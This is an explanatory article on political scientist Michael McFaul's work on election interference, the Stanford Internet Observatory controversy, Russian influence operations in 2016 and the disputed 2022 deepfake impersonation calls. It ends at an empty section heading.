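# Michael McFaul on AI, disinformation, democracy and US-China rivalry

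## Who is Michael McFaul, and what part did they play in Stanford's work on technology and democracy?

Michael McFaul (born 1963) is an American political scientist at Stanford University who served as US ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014. McFaul became known for studying Russia and how dictatorships end. Since about 2019, their public work has also covered foreign interference in elections, the use of AI to deceive, and technological competition between the United States and China. AI is a late and fairly small part of that work.

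Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or its proxies to shape opinion or politics in another country. It may use disinformation or true material, such as the stolen Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence spread in 2016. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, which makes it useful for producing fake material in bulk.

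McFaul grew up in Montana, studied at Stanford, and first went to the Soviet Union as a student in 1983. After a doctorate at Oxford on American and Soviet intervention in southern Africa, McFaul joined the Stanford faculty in 1995. In 2009 McFaul went to the Obama White House and designed the "reset", an attempt to repair relations with Moscow. McFaul became ambassador to Russia in January 2012, during large protests against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency, and Russian state media promptly accused the new ambassador of fomenting revolution. McFaul had therefore been the target of a state media campaign some years before writing about foreign interference in American elections.

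Back at Stanford, McFaul directed the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) from 2015 to the end of 2025. FSI announced that Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, took over on 1 January 2026, though many web pages still list McFaul as director. McFaul remains a professor of political science and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

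### Leaders, regimes and trade

Political scientists have long argued over how much of history depends on structure (the distribution of power, geography, culture) and how much on the people in charge. In *My Interview with The Wire China*, McFaul (2026) sides with those who emphasize leaders: "I think individuals matter, regime type matters." McFaul already held this view thirty years ago, and held it more strongly after spending five years in government and watching leaders such as Barack Obama change the course of events. That experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who works beside a president can't see what a different president would have done in the same position.

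McFaul thinks a country's regime type, meaning whether it is a democracy or an autocracy, shapes what its government wants abroad. In his view, a shared fear of democratic countries, movements and ideas is the main thing that holds Putin and China's leader Xi Jinping together, and Putin fears a democratic Ukraine more than an expanding NATO. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist (realists explain wars mainly by the balance of power), argued in a May 2022 debate with McFaul about the war in Ukraine that Russia was defending its interests against NATO. Mearsheimer's way of thinking also implies that a democratic China of the same size would be nearly as dangerous a rival in AI as the present one, while McFaul's implies that it would be much less dangerous.

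McFaul distinguishes between autocracies, though. In the Wire China interview, he describes Putin's Russia as a personal dictatorship in which nobody else matters, and China as having a ruling party with real bargaining between regional leaders and the centre.

McFaul is also sceptical of modernization theory, the idea that a country will drift towards democracy as it grows richer and more entangled with the outside world. Applied to China, the theory implied that drawing the country into multilateral institutions would in time loosen the Communist Party's hold. McFaul argues that transitions from communist rule have usually begun with a rupture, which is the subject of their most cited academic article. These transitions are few, and many happened within a few years of each other, so they are a weak basis for a forecast about China. But doubting the theory requires no forecast, only the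 observation that trade with an autocracy does not by itself reform it, so anyone who favours such trade needs another reason for it.

McFaul says the work on China came late. McFaul first visited the country in the late 1980s and spent summers teaching and doing research in Beijing in 2015, 2019 and 2023, but told the interviewer, "I'm not a China expert."

### The institute and the Cyber Policy Center

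The Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) is more a federation than a department. It has nine main research centres, which cover regions such as Asia and Europe and subjects such as democracy, international security, food and global health. By Kahl's count, about 150 researchers work there, 50 of them tenured professors. A director does not have much control over the centres. In the handover conversation of January 2026, which appears in FSI's *The Value of Alliances Across Academia and Around the World*, Kahl called them "quasi-autonomous nation states", and McFaul replied, "Exactly, exactly." Kahl added that trying to micro-manage them would be futile. A director can still set common themes, bring scholars from different centres together and speak for the institute in public.

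One of the centres was the Cyber Policy Center, which opened on 6 June 2019 to study technology, security and democracy. Its founding co-directors were Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, and Dan Boneh of the engineering school. At the day-long public opening, McFaul and colleagues presented *Securing American Elections*, a report with 45 recommendations for protecting the 2020 vote. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *'Securing American Elections' Report Offers a Policy Road Map* (2019) records that McFaul told the audience the country should concentrate on preventing the next interference, through acts of Congress and steps that online platforms could take without waiting for Congress.

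The new centre had four programmes, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021). The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of online platforms. The Program on Democracy and the Internet worked on how digital technology affects democratic politics, and the Global Digital Policy Incubator worked on norms for human rights online. The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance followed global competition in technology and housed DigiChina, a project on China's digital and AI policy. Kahl later directed that programme, which by then was part of FSI's security centre. Two more groups joined within two years, one studying the law of platforms and the other, the Social Media Lab, studying the psychology of life online. The funders included the Charles Koch Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Department of Defense.

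The centre later became a joint venture with Stanford Law School, which then shared responsibility for it with McFaul's institute. The Observatory was thus a programme within a jointly run centre, which was itself part of a loosely run institute. McFaul's title alone is therefore not enough reason to credit or blame McFaul for the Observatory's work.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Observatory began in 2019 under Alex Stamos, who had been Facebook's chief security officer during the Russian operations of 2016. A $5 million gift from craigslist founder Craig Newmark's philanthropy paid for a team of nearly a dozen. Renée DiResta, a specialist in how narratives spread online, was research manager. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time*, one of the Observatory's first policy goals was to advise Congress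 and large technology firms on protecting the 2020 election.

In the summer of 2020 it organised the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four institutions that tracked false and misleading claims about the voting process as they spread. Stamos explained how the partnership worked in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023). About 100 people took part, including 50 from Stanford, of whom 42 were student assistants. Outside groups, including a clearing house for state and local election officials, could send in reports. Each report became a "ticket" in a shared tracking system, and a researcher looked into it. If a post clearly broke a platform's rules, the partnership could refer it to the company.

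Stamos gave an example from October 2020. A member of Kentucky's election board reported a Facebook page that posed as the board and asked citizens to report ballot irregularities. A student found a related website and Twitter account, archived them, and traced the website to the owner of a marketing firm who had backed a losing Democratic Senate candidate. The partnership told the platforms, which removed the accounts for impersonation.

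The partnership's remit went beyond uncontroversial cases such as the removal of a fake election board. GeekWire reported that it also covered attempts to "delegitimize election results without evidence". In the autumn of 2020, that category included a good deal of what one of the two major parties was saying.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the Observatory in April 2023. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023) accused the Observatory of taking part in "the censorship of disfavored speech". Platforms had moderated posts on the basis of its tickets, and the partnership had reported that Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok each responded to at least 75% of the tickets that tagged them. Critics also argued that the government backed the project. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford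 researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* cited emails and ticket records as evidence that the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency had worked with the partnership to pressure the companies.

Stamos replied that the partnership could not remove or label anything, that the companies made their own decisions, and that its staff flagged false statements that favoured candidates of either party. It had invited the Republican National Committee to send in reports but got no answer. The often-repeated claim that it had censored 22 million tweets was based on a misreading. That number was an estimate, made after the project ended, of all tweets that mentioned the rumours under study. Neither the partnership nor its successor, the Virality Project, which tracked narratives about COVID-19 vaccines, received public money.

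Stamos has the stronger argument on the numbers, because a response rate counts every answer from a company, including refusals. But the critics' more serious point still stands. Researchers did pass posts by American citizens on to companies, some after reports from officials, and the companies did take some of those posts down. Whether that is censorship depends on whether the state coerced anyone. The Supreme Court could have addressed that question in June 2024, in a suit by Missouri and Louisiana against the Biden administration that had at first named the Observatory too. It left the question open by ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

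By then the Observatory had lost its leaders. Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023, and DiResta left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for other jobs, that three lawsuits had cost Stanford millions of dollars, and that the lab would do no more research on elections. *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (Bond, 2024) quotes Jordan's response, "Free speech wins again!"

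Stanford disputed this. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)*, the university had not dismantled the programme "as a result of outside pressure". Its founding grants were running out, and work on child safety would continue under Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication, along with some research on misinformation around the 2024 election. The two accounts overlap, because Stanford conceded the shortage of money and the Washington Post reported at the time that the political climate had made money harder to raise. The two causes are therefore hard to separate. The real-time tracking of election rumours clearly did end, as the partnership announced on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one.

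McFaul seems to have made no public statement about any of this. A spokesperson and the centre replied for the university, and Stamos and DiResta spoke for themselves. McFaul directed FSI throughout, but it is not publicly known what part, if any, McFaul played in the 2024 decisions.

By 2026 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's list of programmes no longer included the Observatory, though it still included the Observatory's journal and annual research conference. The centre had closed under that name in September 2025 and continues within FSI as the Tech Impact and Policy Center, which Hancock leads. Its stated concern is "human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI", a much broader subject than Russian troll farms, but the quarrel has continued. In 2025 *Stanford’s Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship*, an article in the student publication The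 Stanford Review, attacked a dinner the centre had held for foreign internet regulators, and Jordan sent the centre a letter requesting information and the preservation of its records.

### The World Class podcast

From 2017 to January 2026, McFaul also hosted FSI's podcast, *World Class*, mostly interviewing FSI scholars. Listeners could easily mistake the scholars' opinions for McFaul's.

DiResta was a guest in 2020. According to its description on the podcast directory Chartable, the episode covered how Russian operatives had spread disinformation in 2016 and how, four years later, more of the misleading material came from inside the United States. This was DiResta's field of research, and the description attributes no view of it to McFaul. In hindsight, the shift also helps explain the Observatory's troubles, because a lab that follows false claims from foreign agents to domestic sources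 will eventually study the speech of American voters and officeholders.

A November 2025 episode of the Freeman Spogli Institute's *World Class* dealt more directly with AI. According to the episode list, a panel of the institute's scholars discussed several global problems, including the AI race between the United States and China. The list does not name the speakers, so it doesn't show what McFaul thinks about that race.

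The handover conversation with Kahl is more useful because both men describe their own plans. Kahl wanted FSI to study AI and other new technologies, the companies that build them (some of which would rank among the G20 economies if market value were counted as national income), and existential risks, among which he included a rogue superintelligence. McFaul called this "the agenda for our moment". McFaul himself planned a long study, with Elizabeth Economy of Hoover and the political scientist James Goldgeier, of how competition among the great powers affects other countries. He also wanted to make a public case for alliances and international institutions, in places like Boise, Idaho, as well as in Washington. He did not list AI among his own plans. Kahl hosted a *World Class* episode on AI and other emerging technologies in May 2026.

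## What did McFaul propose to protect elections from foreign interference?

McFaul set out most of these proposals in the first half of 2019, as the 2020 presidential campaign began. On 26 March, the Washington Post published McFaul's column *It's time to secure the 2020 election* (2019), with the summary line "Safeguarding our democracy is not a partisan project." Two days later, McFaul testified to the House Intelligence Committee about the Kremlin's use of oligarchs, money and intelligence. A 108-page report in June set out the full programme.

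After 2016 many people called for an independent commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but none was formed. Special Counsel Robert Mueller investigated the Russian operation, but his job did not include advising on policy or judging the Obama administration's response. *Securing American Elections* (McFaul 2019) offered "a partial substitute" for the report a commission would have written. It was only partial because scholars, unlike a commission, can't compel testimony. McFaul's report takes most of its account of 2016 from Mueller, the intelligence agencies and the press, and its own contribution is its 45 recommendations.

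### Who wrote what

| Chapter | Subject | Authors | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin's aims and actions in 2016 | Michael McFaul, Bronte Kass | 0 |
| 2 | Security of election systems | Herbert Lin, Alex Stamos, Nate Persily, Andrew Grotto | 7 |
| 3 | Foreign political advertising online | Persily, Stamos | 3 |
| 4 | Foreign state media | Persily, Megan Metzger, Zachary Krowitz | 3 |
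| 5 | State-backed disinformation | Stamos, Sergey Sanovich, Grotto, Allison Berke | 12 |
| 6 | Transparency about foreign involvement | McFaul, Grotto, Stamos | 4 |
| 7 | International norms | Eileen Donahoe, Toomas Ilves, Chris Painter, Sanovich, Larry Diamond, Grotto, Metzger | 9 |
| 8 | Deterrence | Lin, Painter, Grotto | 7 |

McFaul was an author of only four of the 45 recommendations, and according to a note at the back, contributors to one chapter do not necessarily endorse the recommendations in the others. As editor, he vouched for the whole set in general terms. In an interview for Stanford News' *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response*, he put a paper trail for every ballot, a proposal from chapter 2, at the top of the list. "There is no greater nightmare than a computer being hacked on election day," he said.

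### Why Putin interfered

McFaul wrote chapter 1 with Kass, his programme manager. Their explanation starts with Putin's beliefs. In the KGB, Putin learned to see the United States as the main enemy. He cooperated with it for a while after September 2001, but returned to the older view in his third and fourth terms as president. By then he saw himself as fighting in a worldwide contest between conservative, Christian, sovereign values and a decadent liberalism led by Washington. McFaul and Kass call this outlook "Putinism". Putin also believed that Washington works to overthrow governments it dislikes, including his own.

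Over the same years, the Kremlin built the means to spread these ideas abroad. It started the television network Russia Today in 2005 and later renamed it RT to disguise its origin. RT's annual budget was over $300 million. The Kremlin added the news service Sputnik in 2014. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with money from Putin's associate Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran social media accounts under false identities.

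The 2016 election gave Putin a chance to use all this. McFaul and Kass argue that he initially aimed to discredit American democracy in general. As secretary of state, Hillary Clinton had criticised Russia's December 2011 parliamentary election, and Putin said publicly that this had sent the Russian opposition a signal to protest. He turned to helping Donald Trump later, when Trump, an outsider who called the vote rigged, unexpectedly became a serious candidate. Trump also talked of lifting sanctions and recognising Crimea as Russian, while Clinton wanted more sanctions and a stronger NATO.

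Those policy differences would have given almost any Russian government a reason to prefer Trump. Even the efforts that did nothing for Trump, such as an anti-Trump protest that a Russian-linked group organised in Manhattan after the election, could reflect an ordinary wish to see a rival divided. The evidence for Putin's two aims is therefore better than the evidence for the ideology behind them. A realist could accept nearly every fact in the chapter and still doubt that Putinism explains them.

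Officials have since argued over the claim that Putin wanted Trump to win. McFaul and Kass took it from the intelligence agencies' assessment of January 2017, and added that Putin said so himself when a reporter asked him in Helsinki in July 2018. The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the assessment and endorsed it in April 2020. In 2025 Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered another review. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) focused on the judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump. New India Abroad's *CIA review finds flaws but does not dispute finding Putin sought to sway the vote* says the reviewers found faults including a rushed timetable and too much involvement by agency heads. They thought the judgment deserved "moderate confidence", the level the National Security Agency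 had originally given it, according to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025). But they found no reason to retract it, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that they called the overall assessment "defensible".

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went much further that July, accusing Obama and other former officials of a treasonous conspiracy. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee called the accusation baseless in their *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (HPSCI Minority, 2025). In *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025), Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had already attacked the way Ratcliffe presented the CIA review, accusing him of encouraging "the rewriting of history".

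Lowering the confidence from high to moderate is a small correction that doesn't undermine chapter 1. Putin's own remark is good evidence of his preference, but weaker evidence that he ordered anyone to act on it. The conduct of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, is stronger evidence of such an order. According to McFaul and Kass, the GRU stole data from both parties but published only what it had taken from the Democrats.

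### What Russia did, and whether it changed the result

GRU officers emailed Democratic staff and tricked them into giving away their passwords. In April 2016 the officers used one stolen login to enter the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee's network, and from there they crossed a private link into the Democratic National Committee's network. They also took tens of thousands of emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. They released the material under invented names and through WikiLeaks, which published the first Podesta emails less than an hour after the Washington Post published a recording of Trump talking crudely about women. McFaul and Kass regard the theft as normal espionage, but they believe no government had previously published an American politician's stolen data to sway an election.

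The Internet Research Agency had 80 to 90 people working on the United States. They posed as Tea Party activists, Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of immigration, and their posts reached 20 to 30 million people a week. The GRU also probed the election system and extracted data on thousands of voters from Illinois's registration database. Nobody has found evidence that the GRU changed any votes.

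McFaul and Kass write that Russia played "only a marginal role" in the 2016 election and that nobody can measure its effect precisely. They add that Trump won by about 78,000 votes across three states, so a marginal role might have been enough. They also list some suggestive correlations. Twelve percent of Bernie Sanders's primary voters voted for Trump, and turnout among Black voters fell. Russian accounts and RT had promoted Jill Stein of the Green Party, who won more votes in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania than Clinton lost by.

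The Stein figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Clinton needed all three states to win. In Pennsylvania, Trump won by 44,292 votes and Stein received 49,463, so Clinton would have needed a net gain equal to almost 90% of Stein's vote, and many Green voters would otherwise have stayed at home. Obama's absence from the ballot for the first time since 2004 was an obvious reason for turnout among Black voters to fall.

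Better evidence came four years later, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It used a survey that had questioned 1,496 Americans several times between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. Respondents had shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect eight months of posts from the accounts each person followed, 1.2 billion in all, and pick out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. This let them check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more than others.

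Eady and colleagues estimate from their sample that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

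The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their central estimate was that the posts had moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. In 95% of their simulations, any gain for Trump was below 0.7 points. Clinton needed to overcome Trump's lead in all three close states to win, and the largest of those leads in percentage terms was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. This comparison is rough. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, which could double the effect, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, which reduces the effect by much more. It looks very unlikely that the posts on Twitter decided the election.

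The researchers did not assign the posts at random, however, so they do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They know which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones people read. Because exposure was so concentrated, the findings about heavy exposure also depend on few people. In this sample, 1% is about 15 respondents.

The larger gap is that the study covers only Twitter. McFaul and Kass thought the stolen emails had mattered most, and Eady and colleagues have no evidence either way on those. Their results are strong evidence against the popular belief that trolls swung the election, but they hardly weaken chapter 1's main claim, which remains unproven. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. This is awkward for McFaul and others who campaign against interference, because if Putin wanted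 Americans to distrust their elections, exaggerated warnings about Russian power help him.

### Paper trails and audits

Lin, Stamos, Persily and Grotto wanted federal law to require a paper record of every vote that the voter can check, and a "risk-limiting audit" after every election. In such an audit, officials compare a random sample of the paper records with the machine count, and they examine more records when the race is closer.

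Suppose a million people vote, and the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%. In one standard method, officials draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for every Smith ballot (0.55 divided by 0.5) and by 0.9 for every Jones ballot (0.45 divided by 0.5). When the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If Smith had really tied or lost, the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the "risk limit" is 5%. If the reported percentages are right, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. A 60–40 race would take about 150 and a 51–49 race about 15,000. If the score never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand.

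The method is the most convincing remedy in *Securing American Elections* because it does not require trusting any computer that counted the votes. However, it relies on the paper ballots being correct. The four authors worried about touchscreen machines that print a ballot for the voter, because voters can skip checking it, and an audit of unchecked ballots may just confirm the machine's mistake.

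Congress has not made either measure compulsory, but many states acted anyway. Georgia used paperless voting machines in 2018 but replaced them before 2020. Joe Biden's margin there was about a quarter of a percentage point, so an audit by sample would have needed around a million ballots or more, and officials counted all five million by hand instead. The count confirmed that Biden had won, but it did not persuade Trump, and no audit can make a loser accept the result.

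### Advertising and state media

Persily and Stamos proposed an explicit ban on foreign purchases of online advertisements meant to influence American elections. It would apply for the 60 days before a vote and cover advertisements about national issues as well as those that name a candidate or party. They included issues because most of the Russian advertisements of 2016 named no candidate and dealt with subjects such as guns, immigration and police brutality. Almost anything can become political, and they give the example of a Nike advertisement with the football player Colin Kaepernick. They wanted the Federal Election Commission, not Facebook, to decide which issues the ban covers.

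They also backed the Honest Ads Act, a bill that would create a public archive of political advertisements listing the buyer, price and intended audience of each, and they wanted it to expose the people behind front organisations. Congress did not pass the bill in the five years after the report, though the largest platforms kept their own archives. Even a perfect law would have caught only a small part of the 2016 operation, because the Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements and got most of its reach from ordinary, unpaid posts.

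Persily, Metzger and Krowitz preferred labeling RT and Sputnik to banning them. A ban would raise constitutional questions about Americans' right to hear foreign media, and Moscow would probably retaliate against American journalists. They proposed that any outlet on the government's register of foreign agents be required to tell viewers so, at least before elections, and that platforms attach the same notice when people share its material. YouTube already did something like this. Twitter had similar labels but removed them in April 2023.

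Labels work only on outlets that are open about who runs them. In September 2024 federal prosecutors accused two RT employees of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid popular American commentators for videos. If the charge is true, RT reached Americans through commentators whom no label would cover.

### Sharing information

Influence operations usually run on several platforms, so when one company removes an operation, it continues on the others. Stamos, Sanovich, Grotto and Berke wanted the companies to set up a joint centre, like those in finance and electricity, to exchange warnings with each other and with the intelligence agencies. They also wanted Congress to ease the privacy laws that hindered this, and outside overseers to give the exchange some credibility. Stamos and Persily took the recommendations to Washington that June and met six members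 of Congress and a cybersecurity team from the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Talking Election Security in the Nation's Capital*.

This part of the programme has seen the clearest reversal. Republicans came to see contact between officials, researchers and platforms as a route to censorship, and the second Trump administration dismantled much of the government's role in 2025. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency stopped funding a centre that passed warnings to election officials. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, and in August Gabbard announced plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on the subject. Companies can still warn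 one another, but they don't have a spy agency's intelligence. Researchers also lost access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following how posts spread, which the report had praised. Its owner shut it down in August 2024.

McFaul and his co-authors asked for outside oversight and warned platforms about the harm of removing legitimate posts. They said much less about what should happen when a foreign operation and an American politician spread the same claim, and the whole arrangement later broke down over that question.

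### McFaul's own recommendations

Chapter 6, which McFaul wrote with Grotto and Stamos, deals with contacts between campaigns and foreigners. By one count they cite, Trump and 18 associates had at least 140 contacts with Russian nationals, WikiLeaks or their intermediaries during the campaign and transition. Most of these were legal. The authors think they should not have been, but what they recommend is mainly disclosure:

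- Foreign consultants would register with the Federal Election Commission, and campaigns would disclose that they use them.
- Candidates would reveal their foreign business interests, most simply by publishing their tax returns. They would not have to sell anything.
- Presidential candidates other than the incumbent would pledge to record and publish their meetings with foreign nationals, above all with foreign governments.
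- A president-elect's team would not meet foreign officials before the inauguration unless the outgoing administration approved.

The chapter does not propose a ban on foreign consultants, although Stanford News described the first of these as one. McFaul wanted to give voters the facts before election day and let them decide what was improper. This approach respects voters and avoids giving the government a new power to decide which foreign friendships are disloyal. McFaul and his two co-authors cite the Alien and Sedition Acts, the internment of Japanese Americans and Senator McCarthy as examples of where that power can lead.

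The disclosure proposals are weak because they depend on candidates who have something to lose by disclosing. The authors wanted Congress to make the rules on consultants and tax returns compulsory, but it had not done so by the 2024 election. A pledge on meetings binds only the campaigns that sign it, and a campaign with something to hide would be the least likely to sign.

### Deterrence and international rules

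Lin, Painter and Grotto argued that Russia kept interfering because the consequences were so minor. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly knocked the Internet Research Agency offline. They called this a good start but "too little and too late", because months of propaganda had already had whatever effect it would have. They wanted the US government to announce in advance how it would respond to interference, follow through every time, and stop when the interference stopped. It could, for example, sanction Putin's close associates or publish true information about corruption.

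The credibility of such a threat depends on the president who makes it, and the authors complained that Trump had not even acknowledged the 2016 attack. To get around this, they proposed a law that would impose sanctions automatically once the director of national intelligence found that a foreign power had interfered. The flaw is that the president appoints the director, and in 2025 Gabbard used the office to dispute the finding about 2016. A president would find it harder to block the sanctions if an independent body made the finding.

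In the chapter on international norms, the seven authors "strongly disagree" with the old objection that a country which funds democracy programmes abroad has no right to complain of meddling. They write that legitimate help aims to let a people express its own will, is open about its source, and does not use false information. An outsider can check whether help is open and honest, but not whether it is well meant, and most governments that interfere abroad would claim good intentions.

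### What the report foresaw about AI

*Securing American Elections* gives AI only one paragraph, at the end of chapter 1. In it, McFaul and Kass predict that deepfakes, "AI text-generation engines" and better networks of automated accounts will spread disinformation and discredit candidates. They add that fakes need not be fully convincing, because people who believe one at first and then see it exposed will doubt genuine recordings too. They also expect more countries to join in, because success will depend less on computing power and technical skill than on quick experimentation and natural-sounding English, which they do not say AI will soon supply.

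In chapter 5, Stamos, Sanovich, Grotto and Berke proposed that platforms invest in detecting machine-written text and fake pictures, sound and video, and tell users when someone had produced or promoted content with AI. They called automatic labelling of altered video "the minimum level of due diligence" for the big video sites. They warned platforms not to rely on AI alone to decide what to remove, and advised them to employ moderators who know the language and the country. In chapter 3, Persily and Stamos noted that campaigns were already using AI to produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a single advertisement.

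This was perceptive for June 2019, but the authors treated AI as an addition to the methods used in 2016 and proposed few remedies specific to it. One recommendation is headed "Establish a norm among candidates to not use stolen data or manipulated content," but its text discusses only stolen data.

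## What has McFaul said about AI-made deception, and does the evidence bear it out?

In the 2019 report, McFaul and Bronte Kass predicted that deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of real people saying or doing things they didn't) would help discredit politicians. Three years later, somebody impersonated McFaul on video calls with Ukrainian officials, and McFaul said the impersonator had used a deepfake.

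### The calls of 2022

McFaul regularly joined video calls with senior officials in Kyiv during the war. In September 2022, Andriy Yermak, the head of the Ukrainian president's office, saw "Michael" appear on the screen minutes before one of these calls was due to start. The caller asked about divisions within the Biden administration. As McFaul tells it, Yermak wondered, "Why is Mike asking me these kinds of questions?" Yermak then contacted the real McFaul, who was not on the call.

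This account comes from a 2024 Hoover Institution article, which does not explain how the impersonator knew when to appear. Face-swapping software could not have revealed that.

That same month, McFaul warned on Twitter that anyone who connected with a Washington phone number he listed would see an AI-generated deepfake "that looks and talks like me". He called this "a new Russian weapon of war." Early the next year he told the news agency AFP, in a story Briefly News ran as *Russia calling?*, that the impersonator had spoken live in Russian to many people in the Ukrainian government and asked questions "obviously designed to undermine Ukraine's diplomatic and war efforts."

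In October the Russian pranksters Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, published excerpts from one of the calls. Sergey Pashinsky, the head of a Ukrainian association of defence companies, had thought he was talking to McFaul. According to *Ukrainian official slams Bayraktar drones in prank call* (2022), an article by the Russian state network RT, he said there was more "PR and corruption" than combat use in the Turkish drones Ukraine had bought. He also said that Ukraine needed only spoken American approval to destroy the bridge between Russia and Crimea. The pranksters edit their recordings, so Pashinsky may not have said all this in the same order or context. The excerpts were still useful to Moscow because they embarrassed Ukraine in front of a supplier and made Washington appear to be giving the orders.

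Hoover's article describes another call, in which Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba confirmed to the fake McFaul that Ukraine had bombed the bridge. Russian media later broadcast the audio. This is the least well documented part of the story. The head of Ukraine's security service, quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine’s Security Service admits attacking Crimea bridge in 2022* (2023), dated the attack to 8 October 2022, so Kuleba would have had to take the call more than a week after McFaul's public warning. He may have missed the warning, or Hoover's article may have confused his call with Pashinsky's, which dealt with the same bridge and apparently took place before the attack.

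If Kuleba did confirm the bombing, he did so months before Ukraine admitted it openly, though Hoover notes that most observers already believed it.

### Was it AI?

There is fairly good evidence that Vovan and Lexus made the calls. The security firm Proofpoint told AFP it had "high confidence" that they did, because the phone number in McFaul's warning had turned up in one of their known campaigns. The pair also published the Pashinsky call themselves. But the phone number does not show how they imitated McFaul's face and voice, and nobody seems to have published a technical analysis of the calls.

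The pranksters' earlier work is a reason for doubt. In 2021 politicians from Britain and the Baltic states said that a deepfake of Leonid Volkov, an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had fooled them. In The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, Stolyarov, who looks a little like Volkov, said he had posed as him using "some brushes and some colors" and careful camera angles. Volkov had identified a picture from the pranksters' account as a deepfake of himself, but they said it was a real picture taken from a genuine video.

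Proofpoint's *Don’t Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests* also describes heavy makeup and reports no sign that the pair altered their voices. They relied on surprise and on how little their targets knew the person they were imitating.

That method would have been much harder to use with McFaul. Yermak spoke with him regularly, and McFaul said of the fake, "it sounds exactly like me." This is only weak evidence for AI, since Volkov's mistake shows how badly people can judge fakes of themselves. Somebody could also have re-edited real footage, as may have happened in June 2022, when a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, called mayors in at least four European capitals. Fortune (2022) cautioned that it was too soon to be sure the age of the deepfake had arrived. Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor* reports that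 investigators later compared the calls with a genuine interview on YouTube and came to doubt that the fake Klitschko was a deepfake.

Both sides also have a reason to prefer their own account. Pranksters like to take credit for their acting, and, as The Verge pointed out, falling for advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for a man in makeup.

McFaul's claim of a live deepfake is plausible but unproven. Hoover's article goes further and calls the episode possibly the first known use of AI to impersonate someone while gathering intelligence. The intelligence-gathering part is also doubtful, because a spy who had won a minister's confidence would normally keep quiet and call again, whereas Vovan and Lexus put their calls online. Proofpoint's description of the pair as propagandists fits their behaviour better, although they could have passed on anything useful before publishing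 the calls.

### What else McFaul has said

Most of McFaul's known comments on AI-made deception are about these calls. He does not seem to have published a detailed argument about generative AI and elections since his short prediction in 2019. His Substack newsletter published a dozen posts between 23 June and 29 July 2026, on subjects including NATO, Iran, drone warfare, populism and working for Obama. None had AI in its title, and one from July, on the dangers of polarization, blames American leaders for division at home. These are only about five weeks of headlines, and he may have discussed AI elsewhere.

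McFaul's 2022 warning and 2019 prediction involve several different dangers. A fake needs to work only once to fool a minister, but to change an election it has to reach a great many people and alter what they do.

### Impersonating officials

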